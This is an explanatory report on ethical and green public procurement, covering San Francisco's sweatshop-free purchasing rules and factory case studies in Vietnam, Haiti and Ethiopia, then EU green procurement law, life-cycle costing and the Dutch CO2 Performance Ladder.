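In October 2025 the city replaced the whole text with Article 151 of its Labor and Employment Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The change was part of a wider contracting reform, San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative, Labor and Employment Codes* (2025).

| | Until the end of 2025 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Over $25,000 and three months | Over $230,000 |
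| Goods enforced | Clothing and, from 2010, textiles | Clothing, with exceptions |
| Factory addresses | Online before work starts | To the city on request |
| Non-profit monitor | Required until city staff can do the job | Optional |
| Wage floor | Yes | Yes, same formula |
| Overtime beyond 48 hours | Voluntary, with one exception | No separate rule |
| If no bid complies | Most compliant bidder, within 15% of the low bid | Waiver |
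| Damages | $1,000 or 20%, whichever is greater | Same amounts |

Under the new $230,000 threshold, an order for 20,000 shirts at $10 each is exempt. San Francisco told suppliers that existing contracts below that amount no longer had to comply either. The city adjusts the threshold for inflation every five years. The exempt contracts may account for little of the city's spending. Across all its purchases over five years, contracts of $200,000 or less made up 59% of the number of contracts but only 1.8% of the money. The share for clothing could be quite different.

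The new text also exempts safety vests bought for public works, clothing incidental to a service, and protective clothing such as firefighting gear, body armour and medical gowns. It still exempts emergency purchases and contracts with other public bodies.

The contractor must now ensure that the clothing does not come from a "manufacturer", meaning the owner of a clothing brand, that uses sweatshop factories or pays below the wage floor. The definitions limit this condition to factories and workers producing clothes for the city, so a brand can still use worse factories for its other customers. The text no longer applies directly to subcontractors at every level. It concentrates on the factories that make and finish the clothes, which leaves out the farms that grow the cotton.

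The enacted text still includes the wage floor, but as an amendment, so an earlier draft had probably dropped it. The supervisors also removed a clause under which the article would have expired in 2035. After a debate, they kept an eleven-member advisory group that recommends which goods to cover. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *President Mandelman's Contracting Reform Act Unanimously Passed by Board of Supervisors* (2025) describes that debate.

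The loss of public factory lists may matter more than the higher threshold. Outsiders may still be able to get a list through a public-records request, but a worker in Vietnam is unlikely to know the list exists. Yet the new enforcement procedure relies heavily on outsiders. The Office of Labor Standards Enforcement must review allegations it receives and consider reliable reports from journalists, international organisations and local groups. Outsiders will find it harder to report a breach if they cannot tell which factories supply the city.

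The city and any monitor it hires can still make random inspections and interview workers. Officials may also create a list of approved manufacturers and treat any contractor that uses them as compliant. This could save small suppliers a lot of paperwork, but an approved manufacturer can move its work to a worse factory, so the list is reliable only if it is checked and kept up to date.

The city can still terminate contracts and begin debarment. The 20% charge is now a "statutory penalty", which the enforcement office may recommend to the body that awarded the contract. That body may be reluctant to punish a supplier it depends on for uniforms.

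Waivers have become much easier to use. The director may waive some or all of the requirements if no qualified bidder complies, if there is only one qualified bidder, or if applying them would harm services or impose a substantial financial cost. Joint purchases with other public bodies can also qualify for a waiver. An official must give reasons, but the city no longer has to prefer the most compliant bidder, limit the contract to two years or impose a compliance plan. In the earlier example, the director could now waive the rules and accept the $1,000,000 bid from a firm that had made no effort to comply.

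### Los Angeles and joint purchasing

Other American cities, including Los Angeles, Berkeley and Chicago, have also adopted sweatshop-free rules. Los Angeles's rules took effect in January 2005, some months before San Francisco's. Under the *Los Angeles Charter and Administrative Code*, contractors sign an affidavit that they and, "to the best of their knowledge", their subcontractors will comply with a code of conduct. The qualification weakens the promise, because a contractor that has never asked where its shirts come from can sign honestly. San Francisco's original ordinance made contractors responsible for subcontractors' breaches and required them to find out where the factories were.

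The two cities also define sweatshops differently. Los Angeles counts work for an employer that has "habitually violated" labour laws, while San Francisco counts work done under conditions that seriously or repeatedly violate them. A single grave breach, such as a locked fire exit, could be enough in San Francisco but not in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles definition depends on the employer's record, which could include violations on other customers' orders, so it is closer to a firm-wide condition and to Wisconsin's list of labour-law violators.

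Cities that buy from the same factories can save money by sharing what they learn about those factories. American states and cities with sweatfree policies formed the Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium around 2010 to do this. Its members exchange information on suppliers and develop common approaches to purchasing and monitoring.

Cities could save a lot of money by sharing the cost of factory inspections. If inspecting a factory costs $20,000, a city with a $200,000 order would spend 10% of its order on the inspection. Ten such cities sharing the cost would each spend 1%. Their combined $2 million order would also give the factory more reason to cooperate than any one city's order could. But the cities would need similar standards, because a report that proves a breach under San Francisco's definition might not prove one under Los Angeles's.

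## What sweatshop-free purchasing changed in factories

San Francisco's ordinance had little chance to change factories at first, because the city exempted most of its suppliers. In late July 2007 it issued five-year exemptions that its controller estimated covered 77% of its garment contracts, according to The Nation's *San Francisco No Longer Sweat-Free*. The city could waive the rules only if no qualified bidder would comply, so exemptions on this scale implied that most of the uniform industry had refused them. The Nation objected that the exemptions crippled enforcement. The city completed its contract with its monitor, the Worker Rights Consortium, only after deciding on the exemptions. The monitor would have little to inspect if suppliers kept their factories' locations secret.

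Suppliers may be able to comply even when none of them submits a compliant bid. If every bidder keeps its factories secret, the city must grant a waiver or go without uniforms. That November, the city added a preference for the most compliant bidder, which gave each bidder a reason to disclose its factories even if the others did not. But by then, exemptions had excluded most of the contracts from the preference.

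In October 2023, San Francisco officials told the city's advisory group that buyers were still struggling to find out from suppliers where their uniforms came from, that few firms bid, and that some were less willing to deal with the city because of its demands (San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement, *Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group Minutes from the October 27, 2023*, 2023). Garment contracts also required a shop or the capacity to customise clothes, which kept bidders away too, as the group later noted.

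By May 2025 the purchasing office had complete information from every supplier covered by the ordinance and had passed all the factory addresses to the monitor. According to the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group Minutes from May 8, 2025* (2025), the official responsible said that collecting the information had once been burdensome but no longer was, and that he had heard no complaints from suppliers. Disclosure was therefore probably never impossible, though the trade may have become more used to such requests since 2007. The official could not say whether the information was achieving the ordinance's aims.

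### Dong Thanh II, 2019 to 2025

The fullest record of what happened after an inspection comes from Dong Thanh II, a small factory in central Vietnam that sews for the brand 5.11 Tactical. The brand's clothes reached San Francisco through Banner, a uniform dealer. The factory had about 274 workers when the monitor inspected it in October 2019. Investigators interviewed 50 of them, some away from the factory, for the Worker Rights Consortium's *Assessment Dong Thanh Garment Joint Stock Co. (Vietnam)* (2020).

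They found a fire exit padlocked ten minutes before the end of the working day. Workers exposed to chemical vapours had only surgical masks, which do not protect against vapour. The factory gave none of the short breaks that Vietnamese law requires. Anyone absent for more than two days in a month lost the whole attendance bonus, even if the company had approved the sick leave. Regular pay was above the legal minimum but below San Francisco's wage floor.

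The monitor followed up in two Worker Rights Consortium reports, both titled *Assessment Dong Thanh Garment Joint Stock Co. (Vietnam)* (2022 and 2025).

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's wage floor, per hour | $1.10 | $1.15 | $2.21 |
| Lowest regular pay, per hour | $0.92 | $1.15 | $1.08 |
| Pay as a share of the floor | 84% | 100% | 49% |
| Short breaks | None | Two a day | Two a day, but two sewing lines work through them |
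| Attendance bonus | Lost after two days' absence | Reduced only for days missed | Same as 2022 |
| Union committee | All managers or office staff | At least 6 of 10 are production workers | Managers or office staff hold the top three posts |
| Monthly overtime | Mostly within the legal 30 hours, some workers at 40 to 60 | Within a new legal limit of 40 | 34 to 39.5 hours for most workers |

Pay rose in 2022, but by less than it appears. The monthly pay that the monitor counted towards the city's pay floor rose by about 1.2 million dong ($52). Two-thirds of that was the attendance bonus, which the monitor began to count once the factory stopped requiring perfect attendance for it. Most workers could earn 300,000 dong of this bonus in 2019, so many were already getting about a quarter of the counted increase.

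By 2025 the factory was paying slightly more in dong than three years earlier, but its pay had fallen to half the wage floor, mainly because the floor had risen by 92% since 2021. The factory was also breaking Vietnamese law by starting sewing-machine operators on 4,053,000 dong a month, when the legal minimum for such skilled work was 4,323,200. Correcting this would have raised the lowest pay only to about $1.13 an hour. Few factories could plan for a wage floor that nearly doubles in four years. The monitor suggested that 5.11 Tactical and the uniform dealers help the factory if it could not afford to pay.

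A condition that requires suppliers to obey local law protects workers less when the government relaxes that law. In Vietnam, an overtime violation disappeared without any improvement for workers when the country raised its monthly limit from 30 hours to 40. Most of the workers interviewed in 2019 said they usually did only a few hours of overtime a week, but by 2025 most were doing 34 hours a month or more. That was legal, though anyone who kept it up for most of the year would exceed the annual limit of 300 hours.

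Management told the monitor that leaving production workers off the union committee was a "mistake", and it removed the managers from the committee. By 2025 the same people were back in the top three posts. Even in 2022, management seemed to have chosen the committee's production workers itself, so the workers had never gained control of the union.

Other changes lasted. The factory kept the guards on its machines, left the aisles clear and still let workers take sick leave without losing their bonus. But it never repaid the bonuses it had unlawfully withheld, and it left its childcare allowance at 50,000 dong, about $2 a month. The exits were unlocked in 2025, but the doors still had fittings for padlocks. The monitor also found new problems, such as toilets without running water. The cooling system's pads still had visible growth on them. Local health officials had measured 32.7°C and 82.5%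 humidity inside the factory in June 2023, when the legal temperature limit was 32°C.

Some of the problems that seemed to have returned may never have been fixed. In its 2022 update, the monitor listed protection against chemical vapours as corrected, but it had relied on interviews with workers and documents from management instead of inspecting the factory. In 2025 its staff saw nobody wearing the N95 masks the factory had promised, and some workers wore the same kind of surgical mask as in 2019. The summary of the 2025 report still lists protective equipment among the improvements that had lasted. The 2025 inspection may also have missed hazards because, unlike the 2019 one, it did not include a certified industrial hygienist.

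It is unclear how hard the buyers pressed. The factory sent its first corrective plan in February 2020, four months before the monitor published its findings and asked 5.11 Tactical to respond. The city of Madison, Wisconsin, and the Sweatfree Purchasing Consortium supported the 2022 update, and San Francisco and Los Angeles supported the 2025 update. These cities had no contract with the factory, so San Francisco's demands had to pass through the dealer and then the brand to reach it. In 2025, the monitor was still urging 5.11 Tactical to require the remaining corrections.

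### Two groups of fired workers in Haiti

The MBI factory in Haiti, which supplied San Francisco through Banner, fired the leaders of two unions in April 2023. Only one union's leaders got their jobs back, although both cases involved the same monitor and the same main buyer, the uniform company Cintas.

The first group was six leaders of a union called SOTA-BO. After the monitor and other labour-rights bodies found the firings illegal, the factory took the six back but paid only part of their lost wages. The monitor then asked Cintas to require the factory to pay the rest, and Cintas did. In November 2024 each leader received more than a year's wages in back pay, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Cintas Offshores Unionbusting to Haiti*.

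The second group belonged to a union called GOSTTRA. A manager reprimanded one of its leaders for wearing a union shirt, and another filmed a lunchtime meeting she organised. Several days later the factory dismissed six of the seven members of the union's committee. It said the dismissals were part of an economic layoff of 53 people out of about 1,500. A statistician consulted by the monitor estimated the chance of this happening without deliberate targeting at less than one in 10,000. If the factory had drawn the 53 names at random, the chance would be closer to one in 100 million.

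Layoffs are rarely random, so the union's leaders might all have worked in a section that the factory was cutting. But management also claimed not to have known of any link to GOSTTRA until the monitor contacted Cintas, even though the union had sent management a protest letter on union letterhead immediately after the firings. Management had also dealt with the union in 2020 over an earlier attempt to dismiss the same leader.

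Cintas accepted the factory's denial and would not require it to rehire these workers. Cintas may have handled the SOTA-BO case differently because it had less to do there. Several bodies had found those firings illegal and the factory had already reinstated the workers, so Cintas only had to insist that the factory pay what it owed them. In the GOSTTRA case, Cintas would have had to tell its supplier that it did not believe the supplier's account.

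Workwear Outfitters, another uniform company, stopped buying from MBI, and so did Los Angeles. Leaving can punish a factory and may deter others, but a former customer has little power to get anyone rehired. By September 2025 San Francisco had no active contracts with MBI either, and the monitor was pursuing the case with foundation money instead of payment from the city.

### Factories that resisted

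A right to inspect is of little use if the supplier refuses entry and the city does nothing. According to the Worker Rights Consortium (2022), the clothing company Propper refused to let the monitor into its factories during a series of investigations, including one at Suprema in the Dominican Republic. Los Angeles had asked Propper to cooperate, as its ordinance required. The monitor still issued findings on Suprema, but it could not check exits, machines or temperatures itself.

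Inspectors who get inside can still be misled if the factory knows they are coming. In SweatFree Communities' *Subsidizing Sweatshops*, workers in at least two factories said their employers forced them to lie to company auditors about pay and conditions. One factory held training sessions before an announced audit and told its child workers to take the day off. Interviews away from the factory, like those with Dong Thanh II workers, are harder to stage and help test written records. Dong Thanh II's payrolls for summer 2019 showed no overtime above the monthly limit, but some workers described overtime of up to twice the limit.

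Hirdaramani, a factory in Hawassa, Ethiopia, made uniforms for San Francisco's public health department. The monitor told the city's advisory group that it had confirmed forced and unpaid overtime, abusive treatment and heat in which workers had fainted (San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement, *Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group Minutes from September 11, 2025*, 2025). The minutes put the wage at 3.5 cents an hour, which they describe as half the prevailing wage, a tenth of the city's wage floor and the lowest the monitor had found outside prisons.

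The figure of 3.5 cents an hour, or about $7 for a 208-hour month, comes from the minutes of a presentation and needs checking against the monitor's own report. The city's web page on the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' ordinance lists no report on Hirdaramani. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* says that in 2018 the monitor found wages as low as 12 cents an hour in its study of four Ethiopian export factories. The much lower new figure is plausible because the Ethiopian currency lost roughly four-fifths of its dollar value between 2018 and 2025, so the 2018 wage would be worth about 2.4 cents at the later exchange rate.

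Ethiopia has no minimum wage, so the low pay was legal there and violated only San Francisco's own wage floor. The case came up while the city's supervisors were considering whether to drop that floor. A member of the advisory group argued that the case showed why they should keep it. They did, though it is impossible to tell how much this argument mattered.

### What made remedies more likely

The clearest successes came when a brand that bought from the factory was willing to press it. Cintas demanded back pay at MBI, and the uniform companies Aramark and Edwards Garments made sure that former workers at Horizon Manufacturing, another Haitian factory, received money they were owed after it closed. A brand has influence because it decides whether to place the next order, and it may buy far more from the factory than any city does.

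San Francisco's own penalties seem to have contributed little to changes in factories. Minutes from three advisory-group meetings between 2023 and 2025 describe negotiations with factories and brands but do not mention a supplier paying damages or losing a contract. If suppliers do not expect the city to use its penalties, they worry mainly about what the monitor may publish and how their other customers will react.

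Universities, which license their names and logos to clothing brands and require the brands to follow labour codes, use the same monitor on a larger scale. In 2024–25 the monitor carried out 36 investigations and remediation efforts for them in 15 countries, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *2025 University Caucus Annual Meeting* (2025). By comparison, San Francisco's web page lists 12 reports in 15 years.

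University codes have also produced some larger remedies. In *WRC Secures Rehiring and a Year of Back Pay*, Mathur and Hensler (2023) told the monitor's member universities that two manufacturers in Haiti had rehired 83 workers they had illegally fired and blacklisted, and had given them a year's back pay. Both manufacturers supplied Gildan, which makes plain garments for many of the brands that print university logos, so complaints from many campuses can reach the same few companies.

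Cities have tried to get a similar advantage by sharing the monitor. In 2023 the monitor compared the supplier lists of Los Angeles and San Francisco and found that contractors for both cities used factories in Mexico, Vietnam, Thailand and Honduras. The cities then shared the cost of its work there. By May 2025 all of its listed investigations for San Francisco overlapped with another jurisdiction, mainly Los Angeles. Madison contributed a small amount, but a plan to bring in more cities did not materialise.

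Sharing has clearly paid for more investigation than San Francisco would have had alone, but it is less clear that sharing gives the cities more power over factories. Both cities bought clothes from Dong Thanh II, and pay there still fell to half of San Francisco's wage floor. Both had bought from MBI, and the GOSTTRA leaders still lost their jobs. Even together, two cities that buy the same brand of uniform may be a small customer, and a factory has less to fear from them than from the brand.

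Local conditions probably matter less than expected in whether a factory remedies violations. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Assessment of Everest Apparel (Ethiopia)* (2024) reports that Everest, which operates in the same city as Hirdaramani, fully remedied the violations found at its factory, including those involving benefits, verbal harassment, freedom of association and heat. Weak labour law and low wages did not prevent a remedy in that case.

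### The missing comparison

No controlled study of a city's sweatfree ordinance appears to exist. Nearly everything known about the effects comes from the monitor's own reports on individual factories. Neither the factories nor the suppliers pay the monitor, which makes it more credible than an auditor hired by a brand. It has an interest in showing that its work succeeds, but it has reported its failures in detail, including that the managers returned to Dong Thanh II's union.

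The choice of factories is a bigger problem. In 2023 the monitor chose which countries to pursue for San Francisco partly because of known labour violations, and partly because it had local contacts or had inspected factories there before. Selecting for known violations makes the supply chain look worse than it is on average. Existing contacts probably make remedies more common than they would be without them. Conditions at a factory chosen when they were unusually bad might also have improved without any inspection.

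Still, the case reports are good evidence for some particular changes. Dong Thanh II introduced its breaks and altered its attendance bonus after the monitor had asked for both changes, and it is hard to think of another reason for it to do both in the same year. The changes applied to the whole workforce, so the condition on the city's uniforms also affected workers sewing clothes for other customers. It is unknown whether the condition affected any other factory, including the sister plant, Dong Thanh I.

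San Francisco could have learned more at little extra cost. Once it had a complete list of factories in 2025, it could have asked the monitor to randomly choose which ones to inspect first, then compare their conditions with those at the factories still waiting. The monitor would have had to survey workers at both groups of factories. A single city may have too few factories to detect anything but a large effect, so a joint study with Los Angeles would have had a better chance.

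## How green public procurement works under the EU directives

San Francisco needed investigators in Vietnam to find out whether a factory gave its workers breaks, but many environmental conditions are easier to check. For example, a hospital can limit how much electricity a new washing machine may use and test it with a meter on delivery. The hospital cannot measure how much carbon dioxide a steelworks emitted to make the drum, or see how a farmer grew the cotton in its sheets, so for those conditions it depends on someone else's evidence, as San Francisco did.

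### Writing the condition

The hospital can set its limit in a technical specification, for example by requiring that a machine use at most 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram of laundry in a standard test. Under this specification, a machine that uses 0.3 kWh gets no more credit than one that uses 0.5. The limit has no effect if every machine on sale already meets it, and if only one manufacturer can meet it, the hospital will have only one bidder.

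A buyer that cannot test products itself can ask for an eco-label as proof. An eco-label, such as the EU's own Ecolabel, is a mark that an outside body gives to products that meet a published environmental standard. Article 43 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) allows a buyer to require a particular label only if the label's rules all concern what it is buying, are objectively verifiable and were set through an open process that manufacturers and campaigners could join. Any firm must be able to apply for the label, and no applicant may have decisive influence over whoever sets the rules, which excludes a logo that a manufacturer designed for its own products.

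The buyer must also accept other labels with equivalent requirements. A bidder that could not get a suitable label in time, through no fault of its own, may offer other evidence, such as a technical dossier from the manufacturer, but must prove that its product meets the same standard. Some labels also cover matters unrelated to the purchase, such as how the manufacturer runs its offices. The buyer cannot demand such a label, but it can copy the relevant requirements into its specification.

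According to the European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the procurement directives, campaign groups and others it consulted consider labels a success. But they often complain that judging whether another label or document is equivalent takes a lot of time and technical knowledge.

Buyers can examine the bidder as well as the product. When the work carries environmental risks, they can ask for evidence of an environmental management system, a set of procedures for tracking and reducing a firm's environmental impact. The usual proof is a certificate under the international standard ISO 14001 or an equivalent. ISO 14001 lets each firm choose its own targets, so a certified firm may pollute more than an uncertified rival.

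The European Commission publishes voluntary GPP criteria that officials can use, with model wording and advice on what proof to accept. By early 2020 the criteria covered 19 groups of purchases, according to *What Influences Adoption of Green Award Criteria in a Public Contract?* (2020). Many sets of criteria have a core version that is easy to check and a more demanding one for ambitious buyers.

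### Choosing between valid bids

EU law lets a public buyer choose the winning bid by price alone, by cost over the product's life, or by the best price-quality ratio, where the buyer scores bids on quality as well as price. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, wants to abolish awards based only on price or cost (EEB 2026).

A price-only award can still be green if the specification is strict. Under the hospital's 0.5 kWh limit, even the cheapest valid machine is fairly efficient. In the European Commission's public consultation, 56% of the public authorities that answered thought technical requirements could ensure high quality when buyers award on price alone, but 79% of the non-governmental organisations thought buyers did so too often. The organisations have a point, because a bidder gains nothing by doing better than the limit unless the buyer gives marks for it.

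According to the European Commission, the proposed minimum of 30% for quality would still let buyers award on price alone if the specification or contract terms ensured sufficient quality. The law firm Clifford Chance expects the minimum to matter mainly in smaller purchases, since buyers usually score quality in large ones already. It also notes that the Commission's internal scrutiny board first gave the plan a negative opinion, then approved it only "with reservations" in June 2026.

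### Life-cycle costing

A cheap machine can be expensive to own. Life-cycle costing lets the hospital compare machines on everything they will cost:

life-cycle cost = purchase price + use + maintenance + disposal + (carbon price × tonnes emitted)

Article 68 allows buyers to count the cost of emissions and other environmental damage if the monetary value of that damage can be determined and verified. For example, a hospital choosing between two machines that it expects to run for ten years could include the cost of each machine's emissions over that period.

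| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | €40,000 | €53,000 |
| Electricity used | 200,000 kWh | 140,000 kWh |
| Electricity cost at €0.20 per kWh | €40,000 | €28,000 |
| Maintenance | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Disposal | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Total before emissions | €89,000 | €90,000 |
| Emissions at 0.3 kg per kWh | 60 tonnes | 42 tonnes |
| Total at €100 per tonne | €95,000 | €94,200 |
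| Total at €30 per tonne | €90,800 | €91,260 |

Machine B costs €1,000 more before emissions are counted but saves 18 tonnes, so it wins only if the carbon price is above about €56 per tonne. It would win at €100 and lose at €30. An official who could set the carbon price after opening the bids could therefore choose the winner. To prevent this, the hospital must publish its method in the tender documents, along with the data it wants from bidders. The method for pricing environmental damage must be objective and open to everyone. Normally diligent firms, including those from other members of the WTO's procurement agreement, must be able to supply the data with reasonable effort.

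The electricity price matters more than the carbon price in this example. Even a carbon price of €100 per tonne adds only 3 cents to the cost of each kWh. If electricity cost 22 cents per kWh instead of 20, machine B would be cheaper without any carbon price.

Many public bodies also discount future costs, because a euro paid in ten years is a smaller burden than one paid today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, applied to emissions as well as electricity, machine B has the lower total cost only if the carbon price exceeds about €180. A buyer that adds a full carbon price to the electricity bill also counts part of the damage twice, because European power stations already pay for their emissions under the EU's carbon market and pass some of that cost on to customers.

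A common method for calculating life-cycle costs would mean that public buyers don't each have to devise their own. Article 68 requires buyers to use a common method wherever EU legislation makes one mandatory. The directive originally listed only one such law, the Clean Vehicles Directive, and a 2019 revision of that law replaced its method for pricing emissions with purchasing targets.

### From voluntary criteria to mandatory rules

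The 2014 directive allows green conditions but rarely requires them. In a 2022 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 14 of 34 governments had made some green purchasing mandatory, according to the European Commission's *Assessing green public procurement* (2023). The EU has meanwhile imposed duties on public buyers through laws on particular products.

| Law | What it asks of public buyers | Position in 2026 |
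|---|---|---|
| Clean Vehicles Directive, revised 2019 | A minimum share of clean vehicles among those they buy or lease | In force, with a second set of targets for 2026–2030 |
| Energy Efficiency Directive, 2023 version | Highly energy-efficient products, services, buildings and works in larger contracts, where technically feasible | In force; member states had until October 2025 to write it into national law |
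| Ecodesign regulation, 2024 | Minimum green requirements for products the Commission selects | In force, but the requirements depend on further Commission rules |
| Batteries Regulation, 2023 | Batteries with the least environmental impact over their life | In force, but the duty on buyers starts only after the Commission sets detailed criteria |
| Net-Zero Industry Act, 2024 | Minimum environmental requirements for technologies such as solar panels | In force, with amendments under negotiation |

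These duties vary widely in how firmly they bind a particular buyer. The Clean Vehicles Directive requires 38.5% of the cars and vans acquired by Germany's public bodies to be clean, and since January 2026 only zero-emission models count. But the target applies to the country as a whole, so one city can keep buying diesel vans if others buy enough electric ones, unless the national government gives each city its own target.

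Other duties remain largely undefined until the Commission supplies the details. In March 2026 it proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act, which would set low-carbon requirements for the steel, cement and aluminium in publicly funded construction and vehicles. The Austrian Ministry of Justice's *Table of EU Files with Public Procurement Provisions* (2026) records that by May several governments were asking what "low-carbon" would mean and found it hard to judge what the proposed thresholds would require without a definition. The definition was to come from separate rules under the ecodesign and construction-products laws, but the Commission could not say when it would adopt them. The proposal would also amend the Net-Zero Industry Act so that its procurement rules cover only technologies that public bodies commonly buy.

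A city buying an electric bus may currently have to consult the general directive and separate laws on vehicles, batteries and energy. According to the European Commission, the proposed Public Procurement Act would bring the procurement provisions of such laws into one set of rules, including the Commission's powers to add requirements for particular products. That should make the duties easier to find, though it would not by itself make them stricter.

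### How much public buying is green

No reliable figure exists for the green share of public procurement across the EU, because governments define and count green contracts differently. In 14 member states that reported data to the European Commission, an average of just under 25% of contracts were green. In ten that reported by value, the average was about 37%. Lithuania reported a share by value of 89.3% for 2023, Denmark 59.9% for 2022 and Finland 48.3% for 2023. The Commission warns that governments may overstate their performance in such reports.

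Lithuania's figure needs particular care. Its government had committed to buying only green goods, services and works from 2023, but in September 2022 the National Audit Office of Lithuania found that buyers were not ready (*The National Audit Office assessed the readiness for solely green public procurement*, 2022). Buyers may have caught up quickly, or it may have been fairly easy to get a contract counted as green.

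A count that did not rely on governments' own reports was much lower. *What Influences Adoption of Green Award Criteria in a Public Contract?* covered about 234,000 award notices from 33 European countries in 2018. It classed a contract as green if its award criteria contained an environmental word, such as "environment" or "sustainable". By this test, 9.5% of contracts were green, and they accounted for 21.8% of total contract value. The method misses every contract that has a strict green specification but no green award criteria, and it could wrongly include one whose award criteria reward a good working environment. Both sources suggest that buyers use green conditions more often in large contracts.

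The evidence on how often price alone decides contracts appears to conflict. The European Court of Auditors, which examines how well EU policies and spending work, found that the lowest bidders still won most contracts and that the share of awards based on lowest price rose between 2011 and 2021. Yet the European Commission reports that 63% of contracts in 2017–2024 went to the "most economically advantageous tender", a term usually taken to mean that quality counted. The findings may differ partly because the term has legally covered price-only awards too since 2014.

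Even the Commission's figure is down from 70% in 2006–2010, contrary to the aim of the 2014 reform. A study for the Commission attributes much of the fall to changes in which countries were buying and which procedures they used. After allowing for these changes, it finds that buyers' use of criteria other than price was fairly stable and has risen since a low point in 2017.

### The CO2 Performance Ladder

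The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder gives bidders an advantage for how they manage carbon emissions across their whole company. ProRail, which runs the Dutch rail network, introduced it in 2009, and the independent foundation SKAO now manages it. It is most common in construction and infrastructure.

A company on the Ladder has to measure its emissions, set targets for reducing them, publish its progress and work with others in its supply chain. For most of its history the Ladder has had five levels, but a version launched in 2025 has three steps. In the five-level version, a company up to level 3 deals mainly with its own emissions, such as those from the fuel in its excavators and the heating in its offices. Levels 4 and 5 extend this to suppliers and the wider industry, including the emissions from making the concrete and steel the company buys.

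The company pays an accredited certification body to audit the whole organisation, not just one building site. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. Like ISO 14001, the Ladder concerns how a company manages its emissions, so a large contractor at level 5 may emit far more than a small one with no certificate.

To rank the bids in a tender, the buyer subtracts a discount from each bid price according to the level the bidder promises, but it still pays the winner the full price. Buyers set their own discounts. Suppose a buyer gives 1% per level and receives three bids to build a bridge.

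| Bidder | Price | Level promised | Discount | Price for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10,000,000 | 5 | 5% | €9,500,000 |
| B | €9,800,000 | 3 | 3% | €9,506,000 |
| C | €9,600,000 | None | None | €9,600,000 |

A wins by €6,000, and the buyer pays €400,000 more than C asked. C's bid was valid and would have won if it had been under €9,500,000. The Ladder stays voluntary because a company that does not want an auditor in its offices can compete on price instead.

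*The Innovation Impact of CO2PL-Based Public Procurement* (Ryu, Schotanus and Titl, 2026) reports that tender documents commonly let a bidder promise a level and prove it with a certificate within one or two years of the award. This lets newcomers compete, but it also tempts firms to promise a level they never intend to reach. Without the discount, A would have had to cut its price by more than €494,000 to beat B. A €500,000 penalty for failing to get the certificate would therefore be just enough to remove the gain from a false promise, and a €100,000 penalty would leave a dishonest bidder well ahead. The buyer is very likely to discover a false promise, since it only has to ask for the certificate.

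EU law does not let a buyer give marks for a company's general policies. The Ladder is meant to satisfy this rule by requiring the bidder to promise to carry out the contract at a certain level. The company's certificate serves as proof, though some bidders submit a declaration for the individual project instead. The certificate is only loosely linked to the contract, because a contractor could make most of its carbon savings at sites unrelated to the bridge and still get the discount on the bridge contract.

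The looseness also makes the scheme useful. A single buyer could rarely pay enough to change a whole company, but a contractor can use one certificate in every tender that accepts the Ladder. If managing emissions costs a contractor €150,000 a year, a €10 million contract with a 5% discount may justify the expense, as may several smaller contracts from different towns.

Only a minority of Dutch public procurement uses the Ladder so far. Ryu and colleagues searched Dutch tender documents for mentions of it and matched the winners to SKAO's list of certificates. Of the 20,223 firms in their procurement data, 1,927 had held a certificate at some point. The number of firms winning a Ladder contract peaked at 598 in 2022. Firms were certified in 7,289 firm-years (one firm in one year) but won a Ladder contract in only 3,557. In more than half of their certified years, then, firms won no contract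 that the search identified as using the Ladder. They may have lost the tenders they entered, or kept the certificate for other reasons.

### Where green conditions fail

A vague condition is hard to enforce. If the hospital asks for an "environmentally friendly" washing machine, every bidder can claim to offer one, and a rejected bidder can complain that it couldn't have known what the hospital meant. A limit in kWh per kilogram of laundry avoids both problems, but the official has to know what limit is reasonable. The Commission's model criteria are useful in practice mainly because they help officials set such limits.

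Other conditions are clear but carry too little weight. Suppose a city awards up to 95 points for price, scored in proportion to the lowest bid, and up to 5 for a plan to cut delivery emissions. If nearly every competent plan gets 3 or 4 points, the best plan gains a one-point lead, which offsets a price only about 1.1% higher. The city can report the contract as green even though price almost always decides it. A 30% minimum for quality may not help much, because green criteria would share it with other aims.

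Labels save work only if someone checks them. An official can check a licence number against the label's public register in minutes, but may need an engineer to assess a long technical dossier that a bidder offers as equivalent to the label. A small town without an engineer may accept the dossier without checking it, or avoid asking for labels at all. Nobody seems to have counted how often either happens.

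Performance clauses are probably the easiest to neglect. A contractor might promise to deliver by electric van and then use diesel vans when the electric ones are busy. The school receiving the parcels has little reason to report this, and the official who wrote the clause may have moved on to the next tender. Notices in the EU's procurement database can show that a buyer gave marks for electric vans, but not which vans the contractor used. According to the Fair Trade Advocacy Office, the proposed Public Procurement Act would require monitoring of environmental and social outcomes through national databases. The accuracy of those databases would depend on what buyers enter, so someone at the school would still have to check which vans make the deliveries.

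## Whether green procurement changed suppliers

In 2010 the Norwegian transport ministry opened a competition for a ten-year contract to run a car ferry. The ship had to be at least 15–20% more energy-efficient than the existing diesel ferry, and 40% of the marks were for quality, mostly low energy use and emissions. The result was the world's first large all-electric ferry. By 2018 its builder, Fjellstrand, had received 53 more orders for the same type, according to Krieger and Zipperer (2022), in *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*

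The ferry is only one success, and most green conditions are weaker, so it cannot show what such conditions usually do. Some conditions only select firms that already meet them, which makes the winners look cleaner than the losers even though no firm has changed its practices. The better studies therefore compare what firms did before and after winning a contract, or compare places with and without a green rule.

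### Who bids

A green criterion affects only firms that want the contract, whereas a pollution tax applies to every firm that pollutes. A cleaning company that uses harsh chemicals can ignore the tender and keep using them in private offices. The criterion changes what a firm does only if the firm does not yet meet it and decides that the contract is worth the cost of complying.

Lundberg and colleagues studied Swedish cleaning contracts and, as Krieger and Zipperer report, found that environmental criteria had no consistent effect on which firms took part. The data cover 337 tenders from 2009 and 2010, in which 341 firms made 4,699 bids. Buyers used 28 environmental criteria, such as eco-labelled cleaning products and low-emission vehicles, and each tender included four or five on average.

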